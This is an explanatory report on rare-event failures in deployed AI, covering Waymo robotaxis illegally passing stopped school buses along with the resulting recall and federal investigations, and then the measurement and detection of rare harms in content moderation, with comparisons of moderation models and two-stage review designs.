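Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In autumn 2025, some of these taxis began passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side, is extended. On undivided roads, traffic in both directions must usually stop, because a child may be about to cross.

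School buses are common in pretraining data because the web has plenty of pictures of them. But a robotaxi rarely encounters a stopped bus with its signals on, and an error when it does could kill a child.

### The first investigation and the recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street on 22 September and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, near children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

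The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA in a letter that it had documented 19 cases, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo had already updated the software on all of them between 5 and 17 November. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 12 traffic citations that the company linked to the defect and reports that no collisions occurred. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal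 school bus passing* (2025).

The Austin district disputed that the problem was solved. It told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, and asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three incidents after 17 November. The counts may differ because the update took 12 days to reach every car.

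### Why the cars drove on

The recall report describes cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its signals were still on. The cars had evidently detected the bus. The error came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

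That feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo installed it widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. A change to prediction that improves driving in most situations can still cause a new error in a rare one.

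The update prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. More pictures of school buses would not have corrected the cars' behaviour. The case resembles the test models that recognised a pedestrian but planned a path through them, except that Waymo's cars did react at first.

The official documents don't specify which parts of Waymo's system are large learned models. The software that predicts other road users' intentions may well be one, but the recall report doesn't describe how it works. The report also doesn't specify whether the priority-vehicle feature is a hand-written rule or was learned from data. The incidents therefore show that a deployed driving system can fail persistently in a rare situation, but not that a large pretrained model was responsible.

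### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At least one incident after the update had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes the incident in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car did and one after, and there were no crashes.

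This was selective prediction. The method works only if the person is more reliable than the system on the cases passed on, and here the agent was wrong about something the car had treated correctly until then. The November update could not have prevented this, because it changed how the car weighs waiting against moving, not how it uses an agent's answer. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No".

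It is also unclear how many of the other incidents involved remote staff. A week before the recall, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking when remote staff may tell a car to proceed past a stopped bus. The agency also requested video of any part the staff played in the incidents.

### The second investigation and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the filing, in which NHTSA reports "a large number of reported incidents", a majority of which happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. NHTSA has not concluded that the update failed, but if it does, it could ask for a new or wider recall.

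Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behavior around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that the company promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. Waymo does not appear to have mentioned collisions in its reply. Its statement that there were none comes from the December 2025 recall report, so it doesn't cover the later incidents.

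Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it seems. Schools are closed for much of the summer, so the cars encountered fewer stopped school buses. A citation also requires someone to record the violation and pursue it. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing vehicles, but without them a citation would depend on a witness.

In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The collision did not involve passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA is investigating it under the title *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

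### A good average record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The latest figures come from Waymo itself and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, all five areas | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
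| Any injury, all five areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any injury, Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |

Waymo also reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. Waymo took the human figures from police records for the same areas and adjusted them to reflect where its cars drive. For the "any injury" rows, it also added an allowance for unreported crashes. The comparison is imperfect, but these adjustments are unlikely to account for differences this large.

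The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin, the IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

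These figures are compatible with the school bus incidents because they count only crashes, not illegal passes in which no one is hit. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, and even if one more had injured a child beside a school bus, the reduction compared with human drivers would still be 82%.

The lack of known collisions does not show that passing a bus is safe. The Austin and Atlanta districts together documented 25 passes. By the rule of three, 25 passes without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as about 12% per pass. The real rate is probably much lower, since Waymo says the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past.

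### Construction zones and flooded lanes

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 over uncommon situations. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A car could make this mistake by failing to detect the closure or by misjudging what the closure requires. Waymo's crash comparison is a poor guide to this risk because it leaves out freeways, where many ramps lead.

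The other recall, in May, is more like the school bus case. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

### The missing number of bus encounters

Calculating how often Waymo's cars fail requires both the number of stopped school buses they encountered and the number they passed illegally. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, but no public document gives it.

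Waymo's failure rate depends on how many stopped school buses its cars encountered in Austin while the district documented its 19 cases. With an assumed total of 1,000 encounters, the cars would have failed 1.9% of the time, or about once in 53 encounters. With an assumed total of 20,000, the rate would be 0.095%, or about once in 1,050.

The number of encounters also matters for judging the update, because most of the incidents came after it, but so did most of the driving. The table compares two possible totals for the encounters after the update, given 100 incidents, 40 of them before it. All the counts are invented for illustration.

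| | Before the update | After, with few encounters | After, with many encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses encountered | 5,000 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| Buses passed illegally | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Failure rate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

If there were 7,500 encounters after the update, the update made no difference. If there were 30,000, it prevented three quarters of the failures that would otherwise have happened, even though 60% of all incidents came after the update.

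Mileage suggests that encounters increased a great deal. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles between mid-September 2025, when the faulty release became widespread, and 17 November. They drove roughly 135 million miles from then until the end of June 2026, more than seven times as far. But "a majority" could mean far more than 60%. If 95 of the 100 incidents had come after the update, the failure rate would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.3% even with 30,000 encounters.

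The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it depends on who was recording violations. Los Angeles's main school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented traffic violations around its buses, although Waymo has driven about three times as far in Los Angeles as in Austin. The cars may behave better there or encounter fewer stopped buses, or the district may record fewer violations. Other districts did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

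Testing Waymo's claim to do better than human drivers requires the same information about people. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no rates. Human drivers do it often, as the five other vehicles in the January incident show. But their mistakes are mostly independent, whereas Waymo's cars share software, so one faulty release can cause the same mistake across the whole fleet.

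## Content moderation for uncommon harms

Content moderation means sorting posts, videos or chatbot messages into harm categories, such as threats, sexual content or signs of suicidal intent. A company may then remove the item, show it to fewer people or have its chatbot answer more carefully. One item can belong to several categories, so moderation systems often make a separate yes-or-no decision for each category.

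Most of these harms are rare in what people post and type, and rare in labelled data unless somebody has searched for examples. They are not usually rare in pretraining data, because the web contains plenty of writing about suicide, terrorism and hatred. Platforms also publish estimates of how common some of these harms are, whereas no public document shows how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encounter.

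### Prevalence on social media

Platforms estimate prevalence by having reviewers judge a random sample of views and calculating the share that breaks the rules. Google's *Transparency Report* describes this method for YouTube. Because the method samples views, a video with a million views counts far more than one that nobody watched.

In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21% of views on Facebook, about one in 500, and 0.14 to 0.15% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08% of views on Facebook.

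These estimates can change even if people post the same things as before. Violent content on Facebook was at 0.06 to 0.07% at the end of 2024, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, so it has roughly tripled since then. Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events, but in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) it attributes an earlier increase largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Rule changes can also affect the estimates. YouTube's overall figure rose slightly after the company tightened its gambling policy in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

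Meta plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If those tools miss the same posts as the systems that remove content, the estimates will be too low.

Random samples don't work for estimating the prevalence of the rarest harms. In 2019, Facebook's samples often contained too few violations, if any, to estimate how common terrorist propaganda, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-injury, or illicit sales of regulated goods were. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* gives only an upper limit for each, 0.04% of views. By the rule of three, a sample of 7,500 views with no violations would produce that limit.

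Counts of enforcement actions cover more categories, although they depend on what a company looks for and finds. Snap's *India* (2026) lists 133,544 actions in February 2026. Sexual content accounted for 66% of them, self-harm and suicide for 0.3% (420), and terrorism and violent extremism for 0.06% (84). But severe harms can also be common in these counts. Child sexual exploitation was the second largest category, with 30,700 actions.

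### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The table lists its figures.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
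| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Out of every million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people and 0.07% is 700. In the first row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they "may change materially", because small differences in how it measures such rare events can have a large effect on the result. Some arithmetic shows how large. If a detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f, and the true prevalence is π, the share of users it flags is

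a = πr + (1 − π)f, so π = (a − f) ÷ (r − f).

Suppose 0.15% is the raw share of users a detector flagged, and its recall is 80%. If it never flags an unaffected user, the true prevalence is 0.19%. If it wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000, the true prevalence is 0.13%, and if it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 0.06%. OpenAI's post doesn't give the recall or the false-positive rate.

Because real cases are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it selected as likely to cause bad responses. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The test is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often either one fails in ordinary use.

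### Choosing which messages to label

An annotator who reads random messages to find a harm with a prevalence of 0.03% will need to read about 3,300 for each example. Active learning saves much of this work by using an early version of the classifier to choose which messages people label. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI used it to build a moderation classifier:

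1. Score a large random sample of user messages with the current classifier.
2. Select some messages at random, some with a high score for a harm category, and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have people label the selected messages, add them to the training data and retrain the classifier.

To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 messages and labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful threats, the rarest category, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, a 22-fold difference. If those shares cover all three rounds, active learning found about 40 threats and random selection about 2, so the 22-fold figure is very rough. The classifier trained on the actively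 chosen messages improved more in every category than the one trained on randomly chosen messages.

Active learning has trouble finding kinds of harm that the classifier gives low scores, because only the random selection can pick them up. It also needs a first classifier, and public datasets contained hardly any examples of self-harm or graphic violence to train one on. Markov and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write some, varying details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. For categories that were still rare after several rounds, they gave GPT-3 real examples to imitate and had people label the results.

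Rechecking random messages is a poor way to audit labels for rare harms. Almost every message is harmless, so the auditor's agreement with the annotators will be close to 100%. For each category, the researchers instead audited ten messages that annotators had marked as harmful and ten to which the classifier assigned a probability of harm above 50%.

### What each source of data added

The researchers also compared classifiers trained on three datasets. The first had 90,000 public examples, the second added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the third added 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's users. The table gives each category's prevalence among randomly selected messages and its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all alarm thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

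| Category | Prevalence | Public data | With synthetic examples | With user messages too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
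| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |

User messages helped most with self-harm, where the score rose sevenfold. The synthetic examples had barely helped there, and adding them lowered the score for graphic violence. The researchers had designed the synthetic examples mainly to stop the classifier from treating any mention of a demographic group as hateful. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were harmful, and the classifier learned to flag the phrase itself. The synthetic examples paired the same negative statements with names of groups and names of objects, so the classifier had to consider both the statement and its target. As a result, they brought some of the largest gains on hateful content and hateful threats.

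More synthetic data sometimes made the classifier worse. This happened when Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as they had real labelled ones and took the labels from the instructions given to GPT-3 instead of from people.

### Prompted models and dedicated moderation models

Developers now have three main ways to detect harmful messages. They can prompt a general language model to classify each message, use a model trained specifically for moderation, or train a small classifier on the internal activity of the chatbot they already run.

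*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared the first two kinds on 1,400 requests to a chatbot, with 100 from each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. Every general model got the same one-line question, without a list of categories. The table shows recall for all harms and for three categories, the false-alarm rate, the time per request, and the cost of 1,000 requests processed one at a time. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

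| System | All harms | Hate speech | Self-harm | Weapons | False alarms | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dedicated** | | | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 94.9% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 92.7% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 76.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 2.3% | 0.34 | free |
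| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 18.3% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |
| **General** | | | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 74.6% | 93.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Ministral, 3 billion | 92.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% | 95.0% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 64.4% | 66.6% | 99.0% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 60.2% | 38.2% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 0.68 | $0.11 |

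The best dedicated moderation systems and the best general-purpose ones were about equally accurate, but the dedicated systems were typically about five times as fast. Size mattered little for overall recall. The smaller Qwen3Guard found more harmful requests than GPT-5.2, and processing many requests at once cut its cost to less than a tenth of a cent per thousand. On self-harm, however, its recall was 11 points lower than the larger Qwen3Guard's. Each category has 100 harmful requests, so its recall figure is uncertain by up to about 9 points either way. False-alarm rates can't be broken down by category because all categories share the same 300 harmless requests.

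The low self-harm scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 probably don't reflect a lack of knowledge. When Waibl and colleagues showed them similar requests together with a harmful answer, GPT-5.2 flagged 95.2% of the self-harm cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 89.0%. The models may not label a desperate person's message "harmful" because the person needs help. The wording of the instruction also strongly affects general models' accuracy. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the whole set from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

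Newer general models have since replaced several of those tested. They might do better, but newer models aren't always better moderators. In these tests, GPT-5.2 did worse than the older and cheaper gpt-oss-120b.

### When a developer has only a few examples

Platforms sometimes have to detect a new harm, such as a newly popular dangerous challenge, before anyone has labelled many cases. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, tested this situation on YouTube videos, half of them harmful. Using only the titles, GPT-4o-mini classified about 69% of the videos correctly without examples and 78.6% with 12 examples in the prompt. The best small network designed to learn from few examples reached 67.6% with the same number of examples. Large models therefore have a clear advantage when labelled data is this scarce.

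GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose to 80% when it also received the video's thumbnail, but this kind of image processing typically took 10 to 30 seconds per video, which is too slow to check every upload on a large platform.

Two widely used moderation services did little better than chance. OpenAI's scored 55.9%, and Google's Perspective scored 50.4% because it flagged nearly everything, harmful or not. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the test includes clickbait and misinformation, while these services mainly detect abusive or explicit language. GPT also helped set the reference labels, which may have favoured OpenAI's models.

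### Specialised domains

Some harmful requests are hard to recognise without professional knowledge. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a question about hiding haircuts is about deceiving someone. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a moderation model for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless requests around them, and trained the model on these requests and general examples.

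On 2,275 test items labelled by experts in the three fields, ExpGuard beat WildGuard, a strong general-purpose moderation model, by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on responses. WildGuard had found 92.5% of the harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' test, so a good score on everyday language does not guarantee a good score on technical language. The size of ExpGuard's lead is less certain, because its training and test items come from the same dataset. Choi and colleagues also kept generated items only if at least two of three language models assigned them the same category. This removed 4.8% of the specialised items and probably made the data easier.

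### Classifiers on a model's internal activity

A chatbot has to process a message before answering it, and a small classifier can reuse the result. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, take the vector that each layer of the model produces for the last token of the message. From labelled examples, they calculate the average vector for safe messages and the average for harmful ones, called prototypes. They then measure how far a new message is from each prototype:

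distance = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

where h is the new message's vector, μ is the prototype and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary. A difference counts for less in a direction in which messages vary a lot anyway. A weighted sum over the layers gives the probability that the message is harmful.

The method adds less than 0.001% to the computation the model needs to read the message. Applied to OLMo2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it had an average F1 of 90.2% over eight test sets, compared with 88.9% for WildGuard and 79.6% for LlamaGuard 3, which are both dedicated models. It matched dedicated models with as few as 1,000 labelled examples. But it scored below WildGuard when applied to each of the three other chatbots in the main comparison, and on the test set that OpenAI released with its classifier, it scored 74.2% against LlamaGuard 3's 79.1%.

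These averages don't show how the method does on rare harms, and it may do worse on them because all harms share one prototype per layer. If self-harm made up 1% of 1,000 training examples, those ten messages would hardly move the prototype, and new self-harm messages might lie far from it. A separate prototype for each category might help, although ten examples would give only a rough average. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

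### Rare categories and ambiguous ones

Rarity alone does not explain which categories classifiers get wrong. In the table from Markov and colleagues, the rank correlation between prevalence and the final score is exactly zero. Hateful threats are the rarest category but have the third-best score, while harassment, which is 18 times as common, has the second-worst. This may be because threats are often explicit, while harassment can depend on who is speaking to whom.

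This result has two qualifications. The final classifier benefited from the search for rare examples, and without the user messages, self-harm had the lowest score. A lack of labelled examples therefore mattered until the researchers corrected it. The validation set had only about 5,500 messages, and a random sample of that size would have contained one or two hateful threats. The set presumably over-represents them, but the paper doesn't give the counts.

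The results of Waibl and colleagues support the same conclusion. Average recall across 24 systems was lowest for integrity violations such as plagiarism and spam (65.7%), hate speech (73.3%) and manipulation (74.4%). It was above 90% for physical harm, weapons of mass destruction and harm to minors. The test has 100 requests in each category, so rarity in the test can't be the cause. Rarity in real use is also an unlikely cause, since far more people presumably ask for help with cheating on an essay than with a biological weapon. However, developers may also have worked harder on the most severe harms.

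The researchers left borderline requests out of the test, so the ambiguity is more about whether a request breaks the rules than about what it means. OpenAI's moderation service found 95.0% of requests about physical harm but only 47.2% of integrity violations and 46.2% of privacy violations. The categories that Markov and colleagues designed for an earlier version of the service include neither plagiarism nor privacy, so many of these misses may be correct decisions under OpenAI's definitions. A developer could fix them by writing a clearer policy, without collecting rare examples.

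People disagree about harm too. In the study by Bonagiri and colleagues, the majority vote of crowdworkers matched the reference label for only 61.2% of videos, when guessing would give 50%. Experts matched it for 91.0%, although their own votes had helped decide that label. Mental health clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. Neither study gives agreement for each harm category, so we can't check directly whether classifiers fail most where people disagree most.

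Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves ambiguous cases out of its prevalence figure for bullying and harassment, counting only violations that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context.

### Languages with little training data

A harm can be common in one language and still have almost no labelled examples in another. About 5% of Markov and colleagues' training data was not in English, and they had not rigorously tested their classifier on other languages. Suppose one message in 200 is in a particular language and 0.09% of those concern self-harm. A random sample of 500,000 messages, the number scored in each round of their active learning experiment, would contain about two messages concerning self-harm in that language.

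Active learning could make this imbalance worse. If the classifier performs poorly in a language, it gives harmful messages in that language low scores and so doesn't select them for labelling. The next version then learns mostly from languages that the classifier already handles well.

An overall recall score would barely show that a model misses more of the harmful messages in other languages than in English. If recall is 90% in English and 40% in other languages, and other languages account for 5% of the harmful messages, overall recall is still 87.5%. The size of the real gap is unclear. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that their results, mostly from English, may not carry over to languages with little training data, but they did not measure the difference.

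Adding languages doesn't have to make a moderation model much worse in English. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, detected 92.9% of the harmful requests in the test by Waibl and colleagues, with 0.3% false alarms. That was only two points below the best system. The published examples from that test are all in English, though, so the result doesn't show how well PolyGuard works in the other 16.

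### Balanced tests and two-stage review

A balanced test set makes precision look much better than it would be in use. The larger Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 harmless requests, so its precision in that test was 100%. By the rule of three, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. At that frequency, a model with a 1% false-alarm rate would be right in fewer than 5% of its alarms. The false-alarm rate could be even higher in real conversations, which include borderline messages missing from the test.

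A two-stage design reduces the number of false alarms. A cheap filter with high recall checks every message, and a stronger model or a person checks only what the filter flags. If the stages have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the whole system has

recall = r₁ × r₂ and false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂.

In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 500 show signs of suicidal thoughts. The filter is assumed to have a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the stronger model a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These error rates are invented, but the filter's cost is that of the smaller Qwen3Guard processing many messages at once, and the stronger model's cost is that of GPT-5.2.

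| Design | Found, of 500 | False alarms | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 490 | 49,975 | 1.0% | $1 |
| Stronger model alone | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% | $493 |
| Filter, then stronger model | 466 | 500 | 48% | $26 |

The two-stage design misses nine more cases than running the stronger model on everything, but it raises a twentieth as many false alarms and costs about a twentieth as much. If a person spends two minutes on each remaining alarm, the review takes about 32 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for having people check everything the filter flags.

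The benefit is smaller if the two stages make the same mistakes, which is likely when a message is ambiguous. If the stronger model confirms 10% of the filter's false alarms instead of 1%, about 5,000 remain, and precision falls from 48% to below 9%.

The precision a system needs depends on what it does with the content it flags. OpenAI has begun sending some conversations that show signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Even if most of those conversations are flagged wrongly, the main drawback is a slower answer. Removing a post is more serious for its author. Meta puts its enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve is a mistake. These figures are averages over all kinds of violation, and precision for a rare category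 could be much lower.

The first stage also limits what the whole system can find, because the second stage checks only the messages that the filter flags. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that when ChatGPT failed to block harmful content, it was usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and describes adjusting the thresholds. In the example, the filter lets through about 950,000 messages, including 10 cases it should have caught, so a reviewer checking them at random would have to read about 95,000 to find one. Checking messages that scored just below the threshold would probably be quicker, but would miss cases to which the filter gave very low scores.
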